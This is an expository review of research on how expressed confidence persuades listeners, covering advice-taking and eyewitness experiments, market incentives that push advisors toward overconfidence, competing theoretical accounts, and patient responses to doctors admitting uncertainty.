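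Across the three conditions, people weighted advice by the advisor's accuracy when the record was free and clear, and by the advisor's confidence when they couldn't check the record or had to pay to see it. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to hurt weather forecasters and sports handicappers, whose predictions anyone can compare with the results. They expect it to help political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too distant to check. They recommend that advisors who suspect they may be wrong express less confidence, because people penalize a hesitant error far less than a confident one.

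The three conditions don't explain why Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident financial advisor even though they had his results. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students may have paid less attention to the results because they had no money at stake and made no predictions of their own. They also point to the small gap in confidence between the advisors. The overconfident one might say 80% where the moderate one said 65%, while the gap in the weight-guessing studies averaged 65 points.

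The advisors' shared record may also have made the extreme one look better than he was. On each of the 18 calls out of 24 that both got right, his probability was closer to what happened. A student who compared the two stock by stock would have found the extreme advisor better on 18 and worse on 6. His errors on those six were more serious, but a student who only counted wins wouldn't have noticed.

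### What people say about an advisor and what they do

Participants' ratings of their advisors did not always match their use of the advice. The two correlated at only .44 in the first study and .20 in the second. When feedback cost something, participants rated accurate advisors as more credible than inaccurate ones (3.35 to 3.06), and confidence did not reliably affect these ratings. Yet they gave more weight to advice from confident advisors, and accuracy had no reliable effect on that weight.

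The other two groups show a similar gap between ratings and estimates. Participants who received no feedback rated the confident, accurate advisor 3.54, compared with 4.41 from those who could see that he was right. The weights they gave his advice, .89 and .84, did not reliably differ. Sah and colleagues conclude that people only partly presume an unproven confident advisor is calibrated when they rate him, while their estimates looked more like the confidence heuristic.

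One proposed explanation is that ratings capture what people consciously think, while the weight of advice also reflects influences they may not notice. Two simpler ones are that the measure of advice weight may be noisier than an average of six ratings, and that participants without feedback had no other information to use. The last probably explains a good deal. Someone who sees a stranger's face, with an advisor who has seen the whole body, can doubt the advisor and still do better by moving toward the advice. The same person can express that doubt in a rating without making their estimate less accurate.

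When two advisors were always wrong, people in the weight-guessing studies rated the confident one below the hesitant one, but there was no reliable sign that they gave the confident one's advice less weight. A speaker may therefore lose credibility after a confident mistake but keep much of their influence. This limits what the witness studies can show about advice-taking, because they measured credibility, verdicts and whom people believed.

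### How clean the records were

The weight-guessing studies made the advisors' records unusually easy to judge. No advisor had a mixed record, and immediate feedback showed exactly how far off the advisor had been. Sah and colleagues defend the runs of errors as realistic because people often miss this many in a row even when they are trying. The advisor's confidence is less realistic, since people who keep missing would rarely claim 95% confidence throughout.

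A more ordinary overconfident advisor would be harder to detect. Someone who claims 95% confidence but is right 65% of the time will still get all five answers right about one time in nine. Even when they make a mistake or two, a judge has to decide whether that was bad luck. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people discounted the confidence of overconfident advisors, but by less than they should have. The experiments from 2007 to 2013 therefore show that people can use a record that is impossible to misread, but they don't show whether people can learn from a long and noisy one.

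The witness studies had a different limitation. Their participants learned about one or two facts, such as the weather, that had little to do with what they were judging. A single error had a large effect, but partly because participants had almost no other information.

### Confidence and the evidence behind it

The identical twin case suggested that people care about a speaker's reasons as well as the outcome. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) repeated the case online with 108 people and added a second experiment, with 109, that reversed the situation. In both, participants read statements from a confident witness and an unsure witness who had identified the same passenger. They rated each witness from 1 to 6 and said whose statement they believed, then did both again after each new piece of information.

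| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness | Share believing the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both identified the wrong person | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both identified the right person | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
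| Neither could have seen the passenger's face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

In the first experiment, the confident witness lost credibility after the error and regained most of it when participants learned about the twin. His rating stayed slightly below its initial level, whereas MacCoun and colleagues had found a full recovery.

In the second experiment, the confident witness identified the right person. Participants then learned that security camera footage showed the passenger with his back turned the whole time, so the witness couldn't have seen his face. The confident witness's rating still fell below the unsure witness's and below his own initial rating.

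There is a good argument for judging speakers by the reasons behind their answers, since one right answer may be luck and the reasons are a better guide to whether the next will be right. *Speaker trustworthiness* connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. But the second experiment can't separate overconfidence from dishonesty. Participants may have marked down a witness who confidently identified someone whose face he never saw because they thought he was lying about what he saw.

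In both experiments, the unsure witness's rating stayed between 3.79 and 4.10 at every stage, while the confident witness's ranged from 2.67 to 4.79. A speaker who expresses doubt therefore gains less from being right but loses much less from being wrong. People didn't penalize the unsure witness when he turned out to be right, just as they tolerated a hesitant but accurate advisor when feedback was free.

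Weak evidence also lowers trust in confident witnesses when nobody knows whether they were right. In earlier work with Laura Smalarz, Lebensfeld found that seeing the crime in the dark or from far away reduced people's trust in very confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones, so that people believed the two about equally. Jurors who reason this way may be too skeptical of confident witnesses. Some researchers argue that a very confident identification from a properly run lineup is highly likely to be right even if the witness had a poor view. Neither jury instructions nor testimony from an expert who explained this eliminated the effect.

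In a thesis, Lebensfeld suspected that people see confident witnesses who had a poor view as badly calibrated. To test this, Lebensfeld had 752 people read a witness's account of a purse theft. They then learned that she had been right about the weather and the street corner, which she was sure of, and wrong about what she had done earlier that evening, which she was unsure of. This should have shown that her confidence was a good guide to her accuracy and reduced the damage done by a poor view.

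The information had no such effect, but the experiment was a poor test of the idea because it didn't convince participants that the witness was well calibrated. On a scale where 5 meant appropriately confident and 10 very overconfident, they rated the very confident witness with a good view 6.31 before the information and 6.19 after it. Averaged over all versions, they rated the witness slightly more overconfident afterwards. They may have noticed that she had made a mistake and overlooked that she had been unsure about it. A good match between confidence and accuracy on side details barely helped the witness here, whereas one error about a side detail was enough to remove a confident witness's advantage in the 2007 car accident experiment.

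## How competition pushes advisors toward overconfidence, 2011 to 2021

Most speakers in the experiments up to 2013 were fictional, and the researchers decided how sure they sounded. Real advisors choose how sure to sound, and many earn money only when someone chooses their advice over a rival's. If listeners prefer confidence, these advisors have a reason to sound surer than they are.

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested whether competition makes advisors more overconfident by having participants sell advice to one another. Sellers competed for buyers in the first study, while each had a single customer in the second. Sellers were overconfident in both studies, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. A third study found that competition still drove overconfidence when some advisors were better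 than others.

### Selling advice by its confidence

In 2009, Moore described to the press an advice market that matches the first two studies. Buyers guessed strangers' weights from photographs and earned cash for correct guesses. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other participants. According to the behavioral economist Dan Ariely, sellers spread percentages over ranges of weight, and a very confident seller might put all 100% on 170 to 179 pounds. Before choosing, buyers saw the percentages but not the ranges, so they could tell how sure each seller was without knowing the seller's estimate.

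Isegoria's blog post *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009) reproduces a *New Scientist* report of the results. The more confident sellers found more buyers from the start, and sellers gave more precise answers as the rounds went on. According to Ariely, the answers did not become more accurate. When buyers could only take or leave the advice of a single seller, the trend toward precision disappeared.

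Buyers tended to avoid sellers who had been wrong in earlier rounds, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this, according to a longer extract from the same report, in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*. In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing studies, by contrast, free feedback made accuracy matter far more than confidence. However, each participant in those studies had only one advisor, with a perfectly consistent record, whereas Moore's buyers compared four sellers and probably saw more mixed records.

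An invented example shows how a well-calibrated seller can lose business to an overconfident one, even when buyers are careful. Nora is right 70% of the time and says she is 70% sure. Sam is right 60% of the time and says he is 90% sure. A buyer who has met neither thinks there is an 80% chance that a seller's stated confidence is accurate, and a 20% chance that the seller is bluffing and is right 60% of the time.

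Before seeing any results, the buyer should expect Sam to be right 84% of the time and Nora 68%, so Sam gets the sale. If his first answer is wrong, the estimate for him falls to 75%, still above Nora's. If his second answer is also wrong, it falls to 66%, and the buyer switches to her. But Sam will get both answers wrong only 16% of the time, so 84% of the time he still has the customer in round three, although Nora is the better advisor.

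Nora could wait for buyers to discover this, or she could claim 90% too. Once she claims 90%, Sam can stand out only by claiming 95%. Neither has learned anything new about the strangers' weights, and their confidence no longer helps buyers tell them apart. If Nora were the only seller, she could stay honest and still make the sale, because a buyer who would be right half the time alone would gain from advice that is right 70% of the time, as long as the fee was small. This may be why sellers' claims grew more precise only when they had rivals, although single sellers were overconfident as well.

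### Forecasters with an audience

People who make predictions in public also compete for attention, usually with no buyer who loses money when they are wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the quality of political experts' judgment in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He is among the scholars who have criticized advice markets for rewarding overconfidence. These scholars have also criticized the people who consult experts for not holding the experts accountable.

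Some evidence suggests that audiences reward confidence. Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence* describes an analysis of how many followers people gained as they made predictions. More accurate forecasters gained slightly more followers, but the effect of confidence was nearly three times as strong. The comparison depends partly on how the analysts scaled the two measures, and confident forecasters may also have been more entertaining or posted more often. Following someone also takes much less trust than acting on their advice, since a fan can enjoy a bold prediction without betting on it.

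### When the customer punishes overconfidence

These findings support the explanation that advisors overstate their confidence because customers reward it. Radzevick and Moore wrote that customers who reward confidence without adequately penalizing errors are "getting what they paid for". If this explanation is right, advisors can be expected to express less confidence when customers punish them for overstating it.

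Van Zant tested this prediction in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021). Radzevick and Moore had already studied repeated advice-giving, as had Hertz and colleagues (2017), who examined how advisors strategically manage their influence. Van Zant notes that in these studies the penalty for being exposed as overconfident was too small to outweigh the benefits, so he built a setting in which overconfidence was a losing strategy.

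In his first experiment, 216 online workers made predictions about ten stocks. For each one, they saw a year of monthly prices, predicted whether the next price would be above a reference value, and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%. They learned the result before moving to the next stock. About half worked in private. The others each advised a partner, who saw their confidence and could pay a small fee to see the prediction. Each time the partner paid, the advisor earned a ticket in a raffle for $50.

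The partner was really a computer program, which Van Zant based on the choices of 101 earlier participants. In the first round, the program was more likely to hire a confident advisor. After that, an advisor's previous confidence mattered only if the previous prediction had been wrong, in which case each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of being hired by 5%. An advisor who had been wrong at 90% confidence therefore had just over a third of the odds of one who had been wrong at 70%.

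Overall, participants were 81% confident and right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The advisors were more overconfident than the people working in private, and were still more overconfident in the tenth round, after nine rounds of seeing whether the partner hired them. Yet the average advisor would have gained by sounding less sure, since dropping from 82% to 68% confidence raised the chance of being hired in the next round by 11%.

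Having an audience raised confidence by roughly three percentage points. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 28 points, so the audience accounted for only a small part of the overconfidence.

People working in private became less confident after a wrong prediction, while advisors did not. Advisors may have been ignoring their errors, but the difference between the groups' reactions was not quite statistically significant.

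The experiment can't show that advisors never learn from punishment. They had only ten rounds, the partner hired them about a third of the time, and nobody told them why it had turned them down. By chance, some advisors saw a much clearer link than others between their confident errors and the partner's refusals. Advisors remained more overconfident than private participants even when that link was fairly strong, but only 16 saw a very strong one, too few to draw a conclusion. Van Zant expects advisors would eventually learn if a customer always rejected them after an overconfident error and always hired them after a well-calibrated answer.

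### Self-promotion, self-deception or helpfulness

Van Zant's next three experiments examined why advisors exaggerate. Each participant judged their confidence about the same stocks or photographs both for an audience and in private. If advisors had come to believe their public confidence, they should have been just as confident in private. If they were exaggerating to be helpful, as Yaniv and Foster's idea of informative estimates might suggest, they should have exaggerated whether or not they had anything to gain.

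The second experiment, with 362 participants, varied the wording of the confidence statement. Some advisors gave the chance that they could "accurately tell" the customer what a stock would do. Others gave the chance that the stock would end up above or below a certain price. For a given prediction, both statements express the same probability, but the first draws attention to the advisor's ability.

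In the third experiment, 220 advisors used the wording about their own ability, and only some earned raffle tickets for being hired. In the fourth, 360 participants were judged by others instead of selling advice. They gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a stranger's weight, and some could earn up to $10 if an evaluator thought they were experts. The ranges contained the true weight only 61% of the time.

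| Experiment | Condition | Public minus private overconfidence, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Wording about the advisor's ability | 0.35 |
| | Wording about the stock | 0.12 (not reliable) |
| Third | Paid for being hired | 0.49 |
| | Not paid for being hired | −0.18 (not reliable) |
| Fourth | Paid for seeming expert | 0.15 |
| | Not paid for seeming expert | −0.11 (not reliable) |

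Participants exaggerated in public only when the wording drew attention to their competence or when they would earn more by seeming competent. Without payment, they were if anything slightly more cautious in public. A desire to help doesn't easily explain this pattern, because unpaid advisors have as much reason to be informative as paid ones.

The evidence against self-deception is slightly weaker. In the second and third experiments, participants always answered as advisors first and then privately, when a scoring rule rewarded them for reporting their true confidence. Their lower confidence in private might have come from the scoring rule or from answering the same questions again. In Van Zant's follow-up, business students answered privately first, without the scoring rule, and were still more overconfident as advisors. But in the fourth experiment, people he paid for seeming expert also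 tended to give narrower ranges in private. The difference wasn't statistically reliable, but some advisors may have partly convinced themselves.

Van Zant then surveyed professionals in fields such as finance, law, sales and consulting, who averaged 13 years in their industry. Each described two occasions when someone asked for their advice on a matter they were unsure about. On one occasion, convincing the person of their expertise was critical to something like keeping a client or winning a bonus, and on the other it wasn't. Of the 94 whose answers he analyzed, 37% said they had conveyed more confidence than they knew was justified when being convincing was critical, compared with 16% when it wasn't. Van Zant encouraged honesty by donating more to charity for answers that a scoring formula rated as more truthful. But the survey relies on memory, and the two occasions could have differed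 in other ways.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) take a similar view of the overall evidence, arguing that advisors give overconfident advice partly because they are overconfident themselves and partly because they believe that sounding confident helps them or that admitting uncertainty hurts them.

Customers may still be partly responsible for advisors' overconfidence, despite Van Zant's results. As he acknowledges, advisors may have learned over a lifetime that people reward confidence, and ten rounds with an unusually strict customer may not be enough to undo that. Competition can also fill a market with overconfident advisors even if no advisor adapts, because buyers like those in Moore's experiment keep hiring the most confident ones. But his results do undermine the hope that one customer can get honest confidence from an advisor just by punishing exaggeration.

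### Changing the advisor's incentives

Some of the evidence for holding advisors accountable is about people who aren't selling anything. Van Zant cites Tetlock and Kim (1987) as showing that accountability can reduce private decision-makers' overconfidence, but his own first experiment suggests that advisors with something to sell may respond differently.

Accountability is probably even weaker outside the laboratory. Van Zant's advisors learned the result and the partner's decision almost immediately, whereas a consultant may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right. Customers also dislike confronting an advisor they distrust, so they may say they can't afford the advice right now, and the advisor can't tell that confidence was the problem. Dropping an advisor who makes confident errors can still help the customer find a better one, even if the advisor never changes.

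Another remedy is to score the advice. A rule based on the Brier score, which Van Zant used for private judgments, rewards people for stating exactly what they believe. Suppose an advisor thinks a prediction has a 60% chance of being right. Saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, the best available, while saying 90% gives a worse one, 0.33.

Scoring rules can discourage lying about confidence, but they don't remove sincere overconfidence. In Van Zant's second and third experiments, participants were still clearly overconfident in private, even though they earned more by reporting honestly. He cites other studies in which incentives for accuracy didn't eliminate overconfidence either.

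Van Zant did not apply a scoring rule to advice that people were trying to sell, so his experiments don't show how well one would curb exaggeration meant to win customers. Small exaggerations would probably persist, because the expected penalty is the square of the exaggeration. An advisor who is 60% confident would lose 0.09 by claiming 90% but only 0.0025 by claiming 65%. An advisor who could gain even a few customers by adding five points would still have reason to do so, unless the penalty were very large compared with the value of a sale.

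Changing how advisors are paid would address the motive more directly. Van Zant recommends avoiding advisors paid mainly for recruiting clients, and preferring those on a salary or with bonuses for client satisfaction. The third experiment supports avoiding pay for recruitment, since people who earned nothing from being hired did not exaggerate. Satisfaction bonuses are riskier because an advisor whose clients seldom learn the outcome might earn more by exaggerating. Sah and colleagues' participants relied heavily on confidence when they could not check an advisor's answers.

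The easiest remedy is to reword the question. Van Zant suggests asking "How likely is it that the stock will rise?" instead of "How confident are you that your prediction is accurate?" In his second experiment, advisors who described the chance of an event did not reliably exaggerate, although they had the same financial incentive as advisors who described their own ability. The rewording has no effect on sincere overconfidence. He also tested it only with online participants predicting stocks, so a professional whose job depends on winning a client might exaggerate anyway.

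Van Zant doesn't recommend ignoring confidence altogether. Advisors who know more do tend to be more confident, and one who strategically adds a few points of confidence to every answer may still be surer of the correct ones. A buyer who knew how much an advisor usually exaggerates could subtract that amount, but buyers in Moore's market had at most eight rounds to learn it.

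## Why expressed confidence persuades

The buyers in Moore's advice market preferred confident sellers even though the sellers earned money by being chosen and so had a reason to exaggerate. Researchers have proposed three main explanations of why confidence persuades. The explanations differ in what they assume a listener believes about the speaker, and therefore in when they predict confidence will stop working.

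### Confidence as a signal between partners

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the signalling account in *The confidence heuristic: A game-theoretic analysis* (1995). Their theory covers people who want the same outcome but have different information. It assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen ran no experiments. They also introduced the term "confidence heuristic". According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), Price and Stone used the term nine years later without knowing of the earlier paper.

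Pulford and colleagues illustrate the theory with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between a Thai restaurant and an Italian one. Both would enjoy the Thai restaurant more, but only Ava has heard this, from her sister. The worst outcome for both is to disagree and not eat together.

Suppose that eating together is worth 40 points to each friend at the better restaurant and 20 at the worse one, and that eating apart is worth nothing. Ava's information makes her 80% sure that the Thai restaurant is better, while Ben has a vague hunch that makes him 55% sure of the Italian one. If their information is independent, combining it makes the Thai restaurant about 77% likely to be better. Each friend can then expect about 35 points if they follow Ava, 25 if they follow Ben and none if both insist on their own choice.

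Ben can reach the right decision without hearing Ava's reasons, just by noticing that she is surer than he is. When there are two options and neither is favored in advance, following the more confident of two people always leads to the same choice as combining their evidence, because the stronger evidence outweighs the weaker. This works even if both people exaggerate, as long as they do so to the same degree. Ben also has no reason to bluff. If he pretended to be 95% sure, Ava would follow him and his expected score would fall from 35 to 25.

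Following the most confident person is less reliable in larger groups. If two friends are each 70% sure that the Italian restaurant is better and a third is 80% sure that the Thai one is, their combined evidence makes the Italian restaurant about 58% likely to be better. Following the third friend would then be a mistake, even though everyone was honest. Pulford and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Bloomfield, Libby and Nelson as evidence that groups give their most confident member disproportionate influence, even when that member is wrong.

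The theory also implies that confidence matters most when people can't easily explain their reasons. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others the solution and may convince them without sounding sure, but someone who thinks a face looks familiar can offer little besides how sure they are.

Confidence stops being useful when the speaker and listener want different things. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last at least five more years. Suppose half the cars on the lot will last that long. If the dealer made the promise only about those cars, buyers could rely on it. But the dealer also earns money from selling the others, and so has a reason to make the promise about every car. Buyers should then ignore it, because a car sold with the promise still has a 50% chance of not lasting five years.

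People seem to take conflicting interests into account. Woo describes an experiment by Watson and Morgan (2025) in which participants took significantly less advice from competing advisors than from cooperating ones. This was sensible, because competing advisors were more likely to mislead them. But the result is about advice in general, so it doesn't show whether a rival's confidence loses its effect.

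### Testing the signal in pairs

Pulford and colleagues were the first to test the whole sequence, from better evidence to greater confidence to influence over a partner. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect. Each student had a facial composite, the kind of picture police build from a witness's description, and both looked at the same nine photographs. One composite closely resembled the target photograph, while the other didn't strongly resemble any of the nine. The students could talk for up to two minutes but couldn't see each other's composite, and they took turns having the better one.

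Each student then chose a photograph. Each earned 40p if both chose the target, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces.

The researchers compared the students' choices with those of 32 people who had worked alone in a pilot study. They didn't ask the students to choose before the discussion, because committing to an answer might have made them harder to persuade. In the pilot, people with a weak composite chose the target 7% of the time. Students with an equally weak composite chose it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. The discussion slightly hurt the better-informed students, who chose the target 66% of the time, compared with 73% for people working alone.

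Pairs agreed on the target in 61% of trials, agreed on a wrong face in 32%, and disagreed in 7%. The researchers counted every agreement on a wrong face as a success for the less-informed student. This probably exaggerates that student's influence, since people with a strong composite chose a wrong face 27% of the time when they worked alone.

The students could discuss many features of the faces, including ears, eyebrows and earrings, so the second experiment used simple shapes to make reasons matter less. The 82 participants judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. In each pair, one member saw a third shape close in size to one of the two, while the other saw one midway between them. The pairs' answers followed the better-informed member's evidence in 86% of trials and the partner's in 8%.

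Some of these pairs would have agreed without talking. In a pilot study, people working alone chose the right shape 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% of the time with weak evidence. If one person with each kind of evidence chose separately, both would be right about 48% of the time, both would be wrong about 4% of the time, and they would disagree the other 48%. With discussion, pairs disagreed only 6% of the time, and nearly all the extra agreement was on the right shape. Pairs who would otherwise have disagreed therefore usually settled on the better-informed partner's choice.

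However, students could agree with a partner without believing them. Suppose one student thinks there is a 70% chance that the other is wrong, but the other refuses to change their answer. Giving in earns 26p on average, while holding out earns nothing. With faces, the less-informed students did seem to become more convinced. They were 57% confident after the discussion, while people in the pilot with the same weak composites were under 40% confident. With shapes, the less-informed students were 68% confident, slightly below the pilot participants, so they may have gone along with a surer partner to get paid.

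A student with strong evidence is also harder to talk out of an answer, so the experiments can't isolate how much the expressed confidence contributed.

The third experiment tested whether confidence depends on tone of voice and facial expression. Some of its 39 pairs discussed the shapes face to face, while others sent instant messages from separate rooms. The researchers expected the face-to-face pairs to do better, but the two groups did about equally well. Overall, the better-informed student prevailed in 85% of trials and the less-informed one in 10%.

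The researchers concluded that people express confidence mainly through words, but the messages were very short and usually didn't mention confidence. The clearest difference was that the better-informed student suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. Students who more often suggested an answer first also persuaded their partners more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. A quick answer may have signaled confidence, since unsure people tend to hesitate. But speed can't explain everything, because the better-informed student must have prevailed on at least 12% of trials after the partner had answered first.

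### Confidence as a route to status

The status account began as an explanation of why so many people believe they are better than others. Psychologists had mostly argued that this belief protects self-esteem. Anderson and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, proposed that the belief also raises people's social status, meaning the respect and influence they have in a group. They use "overconfidence" to mean this belief, not excessive certainty about particular answers.

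They tested the idea in six studies. In the first three, overconfidence led to higher status, both in groups that met briefly and in longer-lasting groups. Some of the evidence came from people's natural overconfidence and some from experiments. The experiments matter because naturally overconfident people might gain status for another reason, such as charm.

The fourth study used lens analysis to examine how this happens. In this method, researchers record how people behave, then test which behaviors go with a trait and which ones observers rely on to judge it. Overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent to others. In the last two studies, wanting status made people more overconfident.

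In this account, a listener only has to mistake a confident manner for competence to be persuaded. The listener doesn't need to share the speaker's goal or know that the speaker wants status. Someone who noticed the speaker's ambition would probably be less impressed. The account also predicts that confident people will have influence even when they have no better evidence than anyone else.

In *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, Wesson (2005) ran nine experiments on everyday expressions of confidence. Participants saw more confident speakers as more competent, but they liked speakers less when the speakers were too confident. Sounding very sure may therefore help someone get hired as an expert but make them less welcome as a colleague.

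People may keep the benefits of overconfidence even after others discover how able they really are. Earlier studies had used settings where group members were unlikely to find this out. In the three studies in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013), group members did find out, and they still viewed the overconfident people positively.

This seems to contradict the witness and weight-guessing studies, in which people gave low ratings to confident speakers who were wrong. One possible reason is that those speakers had made specific claims that turned out to be false, while a group member who merely acts like the most capable person has said nothing that others can disprove.

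### Confidence as a commitment

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues proposed the commitment account in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017). It starts from the problem that some speakers, such as used-car dealers, gain by misleading their listeners. They argue that people can trust a speaker whose interests differ from theirs if the speaker will lose something by being wrong. A speaker who says "I'm certain" accepts that risk by staking their reputation on the claim.

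The risk of losing future business can make the dealer's promise informative again. Suppose the dealer earns £500 from a sale but loses £2,000 in future business if a car he called certain breaks down. If he thinks a car has a 90% chance of lasting, the promise has an expected cost of £200, so it is worth making. If he thinks the chance is 30%, the expected cost is £1,400, which is more than he earns from the sale. He will promise only when he is more than 75% sure, so the buyer can infer at least that much confidence from a promise.

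A seller's promise that a car will last is informative only if buyers can hold him to it. If only a third of them complain publicly when a car fails, the expected cost of making that promise about a bad car falls to £467. That is less than he earns from the sale, so he will make the same promise about the good car and the bad one.

Vullioud and colleagues drew three predictions from their account. Confident speakers should be more persuasive, which earlier research had already established. Speakers who persuade people through confidence should lose trust if they are wrong. Speakers whose advice was accepted for some other reason should lose less trust if they are wrong.

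In one set of experiments, two people gave participants the same advice, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants trusted the confident advisor more at first, but after the advice turned out to be wrong, they trusted the hesitant one more, although both had made the same mistake. Advisors also lost more trust when people had followed them because of their confidence than because of their competence.

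The signalling account doesn't directly predict this last result, but it could explain it. People who relied on an advisor's confidence learn from the mistake that this confidence is a poor guide, while people who relied on the advisor's training still have evidence of that training. Participants may therefore have been updating their beliefs about the advisor rather than treating the mistake as a broken promise.

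In *Is overconfidence a social liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) tested whether the penalty for overconfidence depends on how someone expresses confidence. Participants evaluated possible collaborators or advisors who were either overconfident or cautious, and who showed their confidence either in words or through their manner. Participants later learned how well the candidates had performed.

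Overconfidence helped at first, whether people expressed it in words or through their manner. After participants learned the results, they viewed people who had put their overconfidence into words more negatively than cautious people, but still viewed those who had shown it through their manner more positively than cautious ones. A confident manner became a disadvantage only when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. The researchers attribute the difference to deniability. A speaker who said "I'm 95% sure it's the alternator" can't deny having claimed that much confidence, but one who only looked sure when naming the alternator can.

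This could explain why the overconfident group members in Kennedy, Anderson and Moore's studies kept their standing while the witnesses lost credibility. But the settings also differ in other ways. A juror decides whether to believe a particular statement, whereas a group member may value someone for keeping the work moving.

### What the listener has to believe

| Account | Why the listener follows a confident speaker | When confidence should stop persuading | What a confident error should cost the speaker |
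|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | The speaker wants the same outcome and seems to know more | When their interests diverge | Trust in the speaker's later expressions of confidence |
| Status | The speaker seems competent | When the speaker's manner no longer looks competent | Possibly little |
| Commitment | The speaker would pay for being wrong | When nobody could hold the speaker to the claim | More than a hesitant error, especially if the claim was specific |

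All three accounts fit the finding that confident speakers persuade people more. They also fit Wesson's finding that people relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less sure of their own answer, since any outside information is more useful to someone who knows little. Wesson also found that feedback on a speaker's performance weakened the influence of confidence without removing it, but this result doesn't distinguish between the accounts either.

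Confidence seems to persuade listeners even without evidence that the speaker has something to lose. Participants in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing studies relied on confidence most when they received no feedback and so couldn't catch the advisor's errors. In the work of Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, a confident manner also persuaded people at first, even though it committed the speaker to very little. If people needed such evidence, a program's confidence score should barely affect them, since it's unclear what a program could lose.

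The commitment account better explains what happens after an error. It predicts that people will punish a speaker more for a clear claim that proves wrong than for a confident manner, which the signalling and status accounts don't predict on their own. But people don't hold speakers strictly to what they said. In MacCoun and colleagues' study, a confident witness regained credibility when the mistake turned out to involve an identical twin.

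Confidence can persuade listeners even when they don't share the speaker's goal, since the buyers in Moore's market preferred confident sellers. The signalling account can explain this only if people learn to trust confidence among friends and colleagues and then keep doing so in markets, where it is less reliable. This is plausible, but it means the theory is a better guide to where trusting confidence makes sense than to where people do it.

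The status account has the least direct support as an explanation of advice-taking, because Anderson and colleagues measured standing in a group, not how far people moved toward anyone's estimate. Pulford and colleagues found some support for it in their third experiment, where students with weak evidence persuaded their partners more often if they had more dominant personalities and were less open to experience. This suggests that a forceful manner can substitute for knowledge. But students with weak evidence persuaded their partners in only about 10% of trials, roughly 45 in the whole experiment, and the researchers tested many personality measures. Dominance didn't predict persuasion when students had strong evidence, and assertiveness had no detectable effect on persuasion in the first two experiments.

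In all these results, listeners believe the speaker knows more. They may infer this from shared goals, a competent manner or a claim the speaker could regret, but no particular one of these seems necessary.

Pulford and colleagues leave open what happens when two people's interests partly conflict, as those of clients and paid advisors often do. A variation on their shape task could test this by giving one student a small secret bonus whenever the pair chose a particular shape, and telling half the pairs that such bonuses existed. If the other student in the informed pairs still followed the more confident partner, they would be doing so without the fully shared goal that makes it sensible.

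## How patients react when doctors admit uncertainty

The signalling account of confidence works best when speaker and listener want the same outcome, and doctors and patients usually want nearly the same one. Patients can seldom check a diagnosis, and a wrong one may not be discovered for months, so they have good reason to notice how sure the doctor sounds. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have studied what happens when doctors sound unsure, and whether they should admit their doubts even if patients dislike hearing them.

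### Five versions of one consultation

In *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988) ran one of the first experiments. They showed each of 304 patients waiting for appointments at a hospital clinic one of five seven-minute videos, chosen at random. In every video, a woman with a heart murmur asks whether she needs antibiotics before dental work, and the doctor prescribes them. The videos differ only in one minute in the middle. Viewers then rated, from 1 to 7, how satisfied they were with the doctor and how unsure he seemed.

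| What the doctor did before prescribing | Satisfaction | How unsure he seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed no doubt | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Left the room for a minute without saying why | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Said he was unsure and prescribed anyway | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Said he was unsure and checked a textbook | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Said he was unsure and checked a computer | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Viewers were less satisfied with the doctor who left his doubt unresolved and the one who opened a textbook than with the doctors who expressed no doubt. The largest gap was 0.6 points, about two thirds of a standard deviation. The doctor who checked a computer did not score reliably lower than the doctors who expressed no doubt. Leaving the room did not lower the doctor's score, although a doctor who wanted to look something up in private would do the same.

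Viewers disagreed widely about the same doctor. The video they saw explained only 7% of the variation in satisfaction, while how unsure they thought the doctor was explained 22%. The second figure is harder to interpret because Johnson and colleagues controlled which video people saw but not how unsure the doctor seemed to them. A viewer who disliked the doctor for some other reason might also have judged him to be unsure.

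Once the researchers adjusted for how unsure the doctor seemed, satisfaction differed only between the doctor who expressed no doubt and the one who left his doubt unresolved. Patients may therefore dislike unresolved doubt for reasons beyond how unsure it makes the doctor seem. But the second doctor also told the patient that she had "nothing to lose" by taking the antibiotics, which some viewers may have found careless.

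The satisfaction score was based on 19 questions, including whether viewers would trust the doctor with their life, doubted his ability and would follow his instructions. Viewers answered the questions so similarly that the researchers averaged them into one score, so the study can't show separately whether admitting doubt damaged trust, perceived competence or willingness to follow advice. The doctor was sure of the diagnosis and unsure only about the treatment, whereas most later studies concern doubts about the diagnosis.

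### What the doctor discloses

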